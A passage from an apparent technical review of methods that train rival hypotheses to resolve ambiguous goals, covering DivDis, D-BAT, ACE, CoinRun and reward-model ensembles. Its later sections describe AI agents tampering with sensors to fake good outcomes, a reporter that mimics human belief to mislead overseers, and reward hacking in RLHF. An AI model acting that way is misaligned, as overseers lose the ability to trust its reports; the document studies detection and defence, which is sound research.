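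A commenter on the announcement suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters, then using the labelled images to find the cluster of smiling "HAPPY" faces (A) and the cluster of unsmiling "SAD" faces (B). If the other two clusters are C and D, one classifier calls A and C happy, and the other calls A and D happy. The commenter did not expect this simple method to win, because the clustering step ignores the labelled images, but thought it showed that the benchmark was closer to a clustering problem than to one about unfamiliar data.

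The criticism is fair, since the unlabelled images include every combination that appears in the test. The simple solution would probably struggle at low mix rates, though. At 10%, C and D each contain only about 5% of the images, and a clustering algorithm might split the faces by hair or lighting instead. Four clusters also allow two more hypotheses that fit the labels perfectly: "happy if either the face or the word is happy" and "happy only if both are". HappyFaces does not test for these, so a good score shows only that an algorithm found the two intended features, not every reasonable reading of the labels.

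The company also recreated the fable of the tank classifier. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and trained an ordinary classifier that relied on brightness. Their algorithm then used less biased, unlabelled pictures to find a second hypothesis. To show a person the difference, they picked the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most. This avoids the useless questions about medium brightness that Yudkowsky had described. But the demonstration was a few rows of pictures with no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that a later paper would explain it.

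### The CoinRun experiment

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had applied diversification to reinforcement learning. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a fixed policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The standard agent probably did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it passed a coin, it kept going until it reached the wall, and in one level it then jumped up and down there with the coin in view behind it.

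The other agents used the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, in five steps:

1. The agent trained on the original levels and recorded which situations brought a reward and which did not. Each record consisted of the last two screen images, to capture movement, with a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward and no other information about the goal.
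3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. The agent could then maximise the average of R₀ and R₁, which Armstrong and colleagues call being prudent. Alternatively, it could show a person two images, one that scored highly under each function, and ask which was right. The answer is a single bit of information.
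5. After the person had chosen R₁, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed go-right policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent given one bit | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The agent given the bit went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall. In another level, the coin was close to some monsters. The standard agent stayed at the left because reaching the far end meant getting past them, whereas the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin.

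Armstrong and colleagues describe this result as more than four times better than the standard agent's because they measure both relative to the fixed policy. That is a reasonable way to exclude coins that lay in the agent's path. But their agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, so it eliminated less than a third of the failures. They do not report how often an agent trained on the true reward in such levels would get the coin, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from a poor estimate of the goal and how many from monsters and lava.

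Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels. This is unlikely to explain the gain, since 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the original training, and practice in running right would not teach an agent to turn back. With 50,000 test levels, the gain is not plausibly due to chance in which levels were chosen either. But each agent has only one figure, with no measure of how much the results would vary if the whole training were repeated.

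Nobody outside the company could repeat it at the time, because ACE was proprietary. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* that a patent was pending. The company did not publish the loss function until 2025. The rates also cannot be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, whose study used a different baseline. A member of that team confirmed this to Armstrong and colleagues, but considered the new scoring reasonable.

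The experiment is also limited to one game and two hypotheses. One bit is enough to choose between two reward functions, but choosing among eight would take three bits. The person could answer easily because each image showed something recognisable, but other hypotheses might differ in ways that no single image would reveal.

Kahn describes ACE as testing which of its hypotheses best accounts for the new data. This test could not have decided between the coin and the right-hand end, because the new levels contained no rewards and so no evidence about which was correct. The unlabelled images allowed the algorithm to separate the two goals, and the person chose between them. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many new levels and that the company wanted the system to find the right objective the first time it met unfamiliar data. A self-driving car, for example, cannot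 explore 50 encounters with people crossing away from a crosswalk before it decides what counts as a pedestrian. Kahn cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman who was crossing a road this way in Arizona in 2018.

### How much of alignment this would solve

Armstrong wrote in *We're Aligned AI, AMA* that solving value extrapolation, meaning concept extrapolation applied to values and goals, is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. He argued that people want AI to produce a world in which humans survive and flourish, but no one has defined flourishing for all the strange futures a powerful AI could bring about. As a system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes. If its goal stays tied to the old model, the result may be terrible, so the goal has to change with the model.

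Armstrong is optimistic partly because people have managed such extensions before, as when a declaration that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women. He also strongly believes, though he said he had not proved it, that the intended goal is usually not far down the list of candidates. If a system is trained on videos of happy people, the goal "make such videos" could explain its rewards perfectly. "Make actual people happy" fits a little less well, but far better than goals about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Even if he is right, an algorithm that keeps only the best-fitting hypotheses could discard the intended one, just as it could discard "help people" in favour of "get a high grade".

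Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, doubted that the number of candidates could be kept under control, because the world always contains something new. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, reaches a new length almost every day, and any goal has an alternative that is the same until the blockchain reaches a certain length and different afterwards. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the set of possible extensions is huge and growing, but said the set of useful and acceptable ones is not. Filan replied that some new features, such as everybody losing consciousness, would matter enormously, and asked how a program would tell these from features like the blockchain's length.

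Armstrong answered that human preferences show no sign of depending on things like the blockchain, and that people, if asked, would say they do not want their values to reverse when it grows. A system could combine several criteria, including simplicity, a rule against reversals for no reason, and people's preferences about their own preferences. Filan kept asking how to write this as code, and Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which people also face when they predict ordinary facts.

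The comparison is fair, but it means the system needs a prior over extensions of a goal, and choosing that prior is much of the original problem. The worry also applies in practice, since a D-BAT model that reverses its answers on images from a new camera has learned this kind of hypothesis.

Others doubted that work on classifiers would help with much more capable systems. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, thought that getting an AI to ask about ambiguous data was a shallow idea but worth implementing. He did not see how it would get a system to pursue a chosen concept in the first place once the system's abilities had suddenly begun to generalise. Gorman had hoped that some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong thought that, after years of work, philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for the time being, and that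 experiments on toy problems would generate the theory.

The later CoinRun result goes only a small way toward answering Soares. After a person picked the coin, further training made the agent pursue it, but this agent had no means of resisting or gaming that training. Armstrong set a much higher standard in the comments on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*. He would be confident in a solution if, among other things, it worked wherever people could fully test it, strong theoretical arguments covered the extreme cases, and determined attempts to break it had failed.

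### Whether averaging is prudent

The prudent agent needs no answer from a person, so it matters whether it is actually prudent. R₀, R₁ and their average all give the same rewards on the original levels, so the average is just another hypothesis that fits the training data. Whether maximising it is prudent depends on what the agent does where R₀ and R₁ differ.

In CoinRun, averaging works because the two goals are usually compatible. If each is worth 1, an agent that achieves both gets an average of 1, while an agent that achieves only one gets 0.5. Averaging therefore rewards the agent for collecting the coin as well as going to the right. The prudent agent did 6.28 percentage points worse than the agent given the bit that identified the goal.

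When the agent can't achieve both goals, averaging may make it give up one entirely. Suppose one route gives a 90% chance of reaching the end and a 10% chance of getting the coin, and another gives a 45% chance of each. The averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the agent takes the first route and will probably miss the coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case to avoid this kind of choice.

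Armstrong suggested to AXRP that a system could instead add the logarithms of the candidate rewards. In the example, the logarithms of the two chances add up to −2.41 for the first route and −1.60 for the second, so the agent takes the balanced route. Logarithms produce diminishing returns, so a large gain on one goal cannot easily make up for a near-total loss on the other. The scale of a reward also stops affecting the choice, because multiplying a reward by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm. If R₀ were ten times as large as R₁, an agent that maximised the average would largely ignore the coin. But if every available action makes one of the goals impossible, the sum is minus infinity for all of them and the agent cannot use it to choose.

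Neither rule can handle goals that are exact opposites. Filan imagined one hypothesis in which he always wants a high bank balance and another in which he wants a low one after a certain date. After that date, the two rewards average to zero whatever the agent does, and one of them is negative, so it has no logarithm. Armstrong replied that most odd hypotheses come in pairs that cancel out. For every hypothesis that a person suddenly stops valuing human life, there is another that they start valuing it twice as much, and the two average to the original value. This works only if the system gives both hypotheses the same weight, and it does not remove a hypothesis that reverses the goal. Armstrong accepted that conservative combination fails when values are strictly opposed, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method".

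## When forced disagreement finds the intended hypothesis, 2023 to 2026

The performance of DivDis and D-BAT depends on the mix rate, which is the share of target data on which the candidate hypotheses differ. Developers rarely know this rate in advance. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods at a range of mix rates, and also varied the network, its pretraining and the number of hypotheses. They always scored the best hypothesis each method produced, so their results measure how well the methods find hypotheses, not how well anyone could then choose the right one.

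### A different mix rate for each loss

Benoit and colleagues analysed a theoretical example that resembles the points in a plane on which Pagliardini and colleagues had compared the two losses. The source data fill two opposite quarters of a square. Each hypothesis is a straight boundary through the centre, and the intended one is vertical. They worked out which boundary the second model would learn after the first had learned the horizontal one.

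At a mix rate of 100%, where the target data fill only the other two quarters, D-BAT learns the vertical boundary and DivDis learns a diagonal, as Pagliardini and colleagues had found. At a mix rate of 50%, where the target data fill all four quarters equally, DivDis learns the vertical boundary, while D-BAT learns the horizontal one with its labels reversed, which gets every source example wrong.

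DivDis's boundary turns gradually between these two cases. At mix rate m, its angle to the horizontal is

β = 90° − arctan((2m − 1)/m).

At a mix rate of 75%, the angle is 56° and the boundary mislabels a sixth of the square. In theory, D-BAT's boundary should flip as soon as the mix rate falls below 100%, because its loss is infinite when two completely certain models agree about even one target point. In experiments with a finite sample of points, however, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually. The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after the other. The standard version was tested only in experiments, where it found both boundaries at a mix rate of 50% but missed the vertical one at 100%.

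The same pattern appeared in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix rate. Changing the weight on the diversity term or using more hypotheses did not make up the loss.

A badly matched mix rate reduced accuracy much less on CelebA's celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the spurious one. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%, while DivDis, again with its heads trained in turn, scored 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. Both fell below 75% when the target data contained no conflicts. The mix rate may therefore matter less on realistic images, although an average can hide a poor result on the worst group. Benoit and colleagues did not test CelebA mix rates between 0 and 50%, where conflicts are present but uncommon.

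### The choice of network

Even at the right mix rate, disagreement alone is not enough to find the intended hypothesis. Suppose the target data are four photographs of cows. One hypothesis calls all four camels, and six others each call a different pair camels. Any two of these seven hypotheses agree on at most two photographs, so they are as diverse as either loss could require, yet none labels more than two photographs correctly. Benoit and colleagues proved that, in general, for N target examples there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that differ this much and do no better than chance.

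Something else must therefore guide the search, and in practice it is the network's tendency to learn some functions more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues measured this tendency by training two copies of a network, from different random starts, on the labels a hypothesis gives, and recording how often the copies agreed on new images. On Waterbirds, the copies agreed 84% of the time when trained on the correct labels and 55% of the time when trained on partly random labels. They agreed 89% of the time for the hypothesis D-BAT had found and 91% for the one DivDis had found. These two hypotheses were clearly not random and were natural for the network to learn, but they were not the intended ones, as their worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% and 28.9%.

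Those networks were trained from scratch, but most image classifiers are first pretrained on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. The table shows how much pretraining and network type mattered on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. A vision transformer is a newer kind of network than a convolutional one. MAE and MoCo-v2 are ways to pretrain without labels.

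| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Transformer, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Convolutional, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The second-best of the ten combinations tested scored 10 points below the best with D-BAT and 21 points below with DivDis. Accuracy after ordinary training did not predict these differences. The two networks pretrained with labels did about equally badly after ordinary training, but DivDis raised one to 70.5% and lowered the other to 22.7%. ImageNet scores did not predict the results either, since the transformer pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet score.

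Benoit and colleagues found similar gaps on photographs of 65 kinds of household and office objects, but there most of the gap between the two best networks comes from the networks themselves rather than from forced disagreement. D-BAT scored 79.2% with the best network and 61.9% with the second best, while ordinary training scored 75.9% and 61.2% with the same two.

The best network also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues used ten kinds of small photographs, and the intended labelling divided them into two sets of five. They added two artificial labellings, one that a fully connected network learns easily and one that a convolutional network learns easily. All three labellings agreed on the source data. In one set of target data, the first artificial labelling always conflicted with the intended one, while the second was unrelated to it. D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully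 connected network and 56.7% with the convolutional one. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two artificial labellings, D-BAT reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the convolutional one.

This follows from D-BAT's need for a mix rate of 100%. The first model learns the labelling that its network learns most readily, and the second finds the intended labelling only if the two labellings always conflict. Benoit and colleagues designed the data to produce this effect, so the experiment shows only that the dependence can be severe.

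Extra hypotheses also did not make up for a worse network. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% with two, three, four and five heads on its second-best network, and these differences are within the variation between runs. D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and the next three each scored about 45%. DivDis did worse with 64 heads, perhaps because its loss averages over every pair of heads and becomes hard to minimise.

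But Waterbirds has only two built-in features, so there was no obvious third hypothesis to find. Lee and colleagues had got better results from four heads than from two on collages with four informative images. Variety among the heads may matter more than their number. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five varied heads measured a language model's uncertainty better than fifteen with identical settings.

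### Selective disagreement

A loss that works at many mix rates has to let the heads agree on some target examples while making them disagree on others. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a loss. It is called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a name Aligned AI had already used for its CoinRun method. The developer only has to supply a lower bound on the mix rate.

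The method sorts disagreements into groups. If each head answers 0 or 1, two heads can disagree in two ways, (0,1) and (1,0), and each of these is a disagreement group. Three heads have six such groups, one for every combination of answers that is not unanimous. Daniels and colleagues define the loss for any number of heads but used two in all their experiments. For each batch of N target examples, ACE does the following:

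1. For each example and each group, it multiplies the probabilities that the heads give to that group's answers. For the group (0,1), this is p₁(0) · p₂(1).
2. For each group, it selects the k examples with the highest products. Here k is N times the lower bound for that group, rounded down.
3. It treats the group's answers as the correct labels for the selected examples and trains both heads on them. All other target examples contribute nothing.

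With two heads, the loss on the target data is

L = (1/k₀₁) Σ [−ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1)] + (1/k₁₀) Σ [−ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0)],

where the first sum runs over the examples selected for (0,1) and the second over those selected for (1,0). ACE multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss on the source data.

Suppose a batch contains six photographs and the developer sets the lower bound at one third, split equally between the groups. ACE then selects one photograph for each group. In the table, head 1 has begun to rely slightly more on the background and head 2 slightly more on the animal.

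| Photograph | Head 1: chance of "cow" | Head 2: chance of "cow" | Product for (cow, camel) | Product for (camel, cow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Distant cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Distant camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Camel on grass | 0.70 | 0.40 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | **0.42** |

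ACE selects the camel on grass for (cow, camel) and the cow on sand for (camel, cow). Each photograph contributes −ln 0.70 − ln 0.60 = 0.87, so the loss is 1.74. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability head 1 assigns to "cow" and head 2 assigns to "camel" for the camel on grass, and the reverse for the cow on sand. When all four of these probabilities reach 0.95, the loss is 0.21. Training has turned a small initial difference between the heads into two distinct hypotheses without pushing them to disagree about the other four photographs.

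ACE also requires confident answers. A head that blended animal and background would be unsure about both selected photographs and would have a high loss. Daniels and colleagues expect this requirement to move the heads' decision boundaries into gaps between clusters of similar images. They assume that human concepts also have their boundaries in such gaps.

### Why the correct heads reach the minimum

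The loss is a sum of −ln p terms, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the heads give probability 1 to every answer that ACE assigns them. If head 1 classifies every image correctly by background and head 2 classifies every image correctly by animal, both with probability 1, then the product for (cow, camel) is 1 for every camel on grass and 0 for every other image. As long as k is no larger than the number of camels on grass, ACE selects only camels on grass. Both heads already give the assigned answers with probability 1, so the loss is zero.

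This fails if the bound is too high. At a bound of two thirds, ACE would need two photographs for each group, but the batch has only one camel on grass. The second photograph for that group would have to be one on which the correct heads agree, and the loss would penalise them for being right. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct heads minimise the loss if and only if no group's bound exceeds its true share of the target data. They also proved that the correct heads minimise the DivDis loss at only one mix rate, which is 50% when each head gives both answers equally often, and the D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 100%.

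The guarantee is limited because incorrect heads can also reach the minimum. Ordinary training passes the same test simply because it ignores the target data. If the true mix rate is 50% and the bound is 10%, ACE constrains the heads on only a fifth of the conflicting photographs.

The proof also treats the target data as a single set, but in the experiments ACE made a new selection in each small batch. With 64 target images per batch, a true mix rate of 10% and a bound of 10%, ACE tries to select three images from each group, but about 37% of batches would contain fewer than three images from a given group. Setting the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate is therefore safer. Daniels and colleagues raised the bound gradually from zero during training, which helped considerably when the final bound was higher than the true mix rate.

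The groups can also be very unequal. In the CelebA target data, one group made up 49% of the photographs and the other 1%. Splitting a 10% bound equally would require 5% from each group, five times what the smaller one contains. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues ranked all the products in a single list and selected the highest, regardless of group. This method did better on the unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones, so the developer also has to guess how balanced the groups are.

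### Tests across mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with complete correlations. The three simple ones were points in a plane, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The others were Waterbirds, CelebA and pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. They set the mix rate of the target data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and ran ACE with a bound of 10% and with a bound of 50%. They scored each method on how well one of its heads predicted the intended feature and the other predicted the spurious one.

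DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which agrees with the findings of Benoit and colleagues. With a bound of 10%, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose, probably because it used a smaller share of the conflicts. With a bound of 50%, ACE beat every other method at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. D-BAT's median score was low at every mix rate. When two features are about equally easy to learn, its first model may mix them, leaving the second model without a clear feature to use.

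The tuning procedure probably favoured ACE. For every method, the researchers chose settings by the total loss on held-out source and target data, without using target labels. This loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT only near their preferred mix rates. The close match is also a practical advantage for ACE, because a developer without target labels needs some way to choose settings. Accuracy on the source data would be a misleading guide, since ACE's source loss was lowest for the runs that did worst on the test.

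ACE should also be usable when the correlation is incomplete. The next table gives results on ordinary Waterbirds, in which some birds in the source data appear on the wrong background. The last column includes the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst-group accuracy, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
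| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

The difference in worst-group accuracy between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. Lee and colleagues had also reported at least 81.0% for DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds, so these figures do not establish that ACE is better at recognising birds. The methods differ more clearly in the background column, where both ACE heads each followed one feature but only one DivDis head clearly did. This matters little to someone who will keep only the bird head, but a great deal if an agent is to treat both heads as serious candidates for its goal.

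D-BAT improved when the source data had separate labels for the background. Its average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%, probably because its first model then learned the background cleanly. However, a developer needs to know what the spurious feature is before they can label it.

### The sensors and the diamond

People can easily tell whether a photograph shows a cow, but with more capable systems they may be unable to tell which hypothesis is right, even when they look at a case on which the hypotheses differ. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good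 to people. For some of these sequences, the video looks good only because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video.

An obvious remedy is to give the predictor a second head, called the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. But at least two different reporters would fit this training:

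- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers throughout training. When tampering is good enough to fool a person, only the direct translator reports it. If people mislabel a training case, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

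Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because it could produce the human simulator. Researchers still use the pair. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites it to motivate training a language model under many levels of oversight quality, in the hope that the model, once deployed, will behave as it would under an ideal evaluator.

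Daniels and colleagues tried to learn both hypotheses at once, using a benchmark that Fabien Roger and others published in 2023. In each case, several measurements indicate whether an outcome is good. The source data are trusted cases, where the measurements are always accurate. The target data are harder cases, where an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The label means "the sensors look right" under one hypothesis and "the outcome is right" under the other.

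Choosing between the heads would normally require someone who can recognise successful tampering. That isn't necessary in this benchmark because its agents never tamper when the outcome is good, so whenever the two hypotheses differ, the sensors look right and the outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore gave ACE only that one disagreement group. The head that learns to predict "bad" on it should be the one tracking the outcome.

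The tests measured how often each method scored a genuinely good outcome above a faked one, where guessing would give 0.5. They used language models with 350 million and one billion parameters, and two of the benchmark's datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories. ACE and DivDis both beat the two simple baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis, especially on the stories.

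A probe built specifically to detect tampering still scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. The probe learns to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements contradict one another, which happens when an agent has tampered with some of them and missed others. ACE did not use the individual measurements, so it might do better against an agent skilled enough never to leave such contradictions, but the experiment did not include one.

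The experiment also gave ACE a favourable mix rate, because about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes and the bound was 10%. The overseers of a real system would not know the rate of undetected tampering, which could be far lower. If one case in 10,000 were a fake, nearly every batch would contain none, and ACE would train its heads to disagree about honest cases.

### Heads that disagree for other reasons

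Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE depends on the choice of bound. They suggest running it with a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data, which should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and then rise because no real conflicts are left. The developer would choose the highest bound before the rise. This signal was very strong on the artificial images and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. But the method requires many training runs, and they set their threshold for a rise after seeing the true mix rates and the test results.

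Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge that the heads may disagree over a feature unrelated to either concept. In the batch of six photographs, the two distant animals had the next-highest products, at 0.19. If the heads had started out relying equally on the background, ACE might have selected those photographs instead. It would then have trained one head to reverse its answer for distant animals, which is possible if the source data contain only close ones. In the tampering benchmark, the untrusted cases were harder and sometimes faked, so the heads could have learned to disagree about difficulty. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for representing source and target data differently, but they did not test it.

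*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to diverge on unlabelled data and treats the images on which they disagree as outliers that belong to none of the classes. This helps when the unlabelled images were collected carelessly. But the heads also disagree on an image of a cow on sand, so such a filter could remove the examples that ACE needs.

Other researchers have tried to do without target data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* reports that earlier forms of forced disagreement hardly work on ImageNet. Five models trained with D-BAT gave an average of 1.04 different answers to a slightly corrupted photograph, as did five trained with DivDis. An ordinary ensemble gave 1.09. The proposed method makes models disagree about hard training examples, which it identifies during training from the ensemble's loss. To save computation, it compares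 one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of each model.

On a set of difficult photographs, averaging five such models gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for a single model, 37.8% for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis. Averaging fifty models gave 50.6%. More models can therefore help when the developer averages them, even though Benoit and colleagues saw no gain in the best single hypothesis. But in the version tuned to detect corrupted images, the five models also gave five different answers to ordinary validation photographs. At most one of those answers can be right, so the models were no longer rival hypotheses that all fit the data.

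Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing*, attached five small heads to a frozen network and trained them to disagree about blurred copies of the training images. They chose blurring because it made independently trained networks disagree more than the other distortions they tried. Three networks with five heads each matched or beat five separate networks at detecting unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, with about 38% fewer parameters. Blurring makes the heads more varied, but it doesn't separate the intended concept from features that appear alongside it. For example, a blurred image of a cow on grass still contains both the animal and the background.

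Disagreement is a count of differing answers, and a network cannot learn from a count directly, so every method trains on a smooth approximation instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that two widely used approximations can reach their best value without maximising the actual disagreement, and noted that optimising D-BAT's approximation is not guaranteed to maximise it either. The paper proposes a replacement that does have this guarantee, and which found more disagreement in almost 80% of its tests. The replacement should give better estimates of how wrong an existing model could be on new data, but it does not help to decide how much two hypotheses ought to disagree, which depends on the mix rate.

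No loss can make up for data in which the intended and spurious features always vary together. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied learners that have labelled data from several environments, in a simplified linear setting. If the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the intended one. As the environments become more different, the number of examples needed falls, in one case with the square of the difference, so a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases in which an exhaustive search would find the intended feature but, under an unproved assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm could. Their learners have labels and do not use disagreeing heads, so the theorems do not apply directly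 to ACE or DivDis, though collecting data from very different settings would probably help those methods too.

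## Rival reward models for language models, 2023 to 2026

Most experiments with rival hypotheses used datasets that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. With language models, the ambiguity arises unintentionally when developers turn people's preferences into a training signal.

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of a next word. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The developer then trains another language model, the policy, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

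### What comparisons leave open

Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 in the scores means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored response, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the function r to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

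A reward model's preference probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of them. This ambiguity is harmless for a single reward model, but it could make two models that rank every answer identically appear to disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed the ambiguity with a small penalty that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

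A more serious ambiguity is which property of an answer the score tracks. Better answers are often longer, and raters may also like answers that agree with them. In the summarisation data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a reward model to judge format but not subtle differences in truthfulness.

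Length and quality are not perfectly correlated, since a short answer sometimes wins. But raters typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*), so these exceptions can be hard to tell from noise. The benchmark RM-Bench includes hard comparisons in which the style of the answers is misleading and their content differs only subtly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters got 46.6% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

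More comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from what they pay attention to. For example, raters who don't care whether an answer is true might make the same choices as raters who care but don't check.

Raters may also want different things. If half of them like brief answers and half like detailed ones, there is no single intention to recover. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish cases where everyone agrees from cases where opinion is evenly split.

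### Over-optimisation

As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the score its answers receive keeps rising, but their true quality usually rises at first and then often falls. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers among its symptoms.

It happens because choosing answers by their scores also selects for errors in those scores. The simplest example is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most s√(2 ln n) on average. With s = 1, this limit is 2.6 for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500.

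Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce answers unlike any that the raters compared. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, measured by the KL divergence. The penalty limits over-optimisation but also discourages real improvements.

### Three ways to combine scores

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

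- the mean
- the lowest score, which is the worst case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used for planning
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose five reward models score two answers, and the fifth notices that answer A is wrong.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
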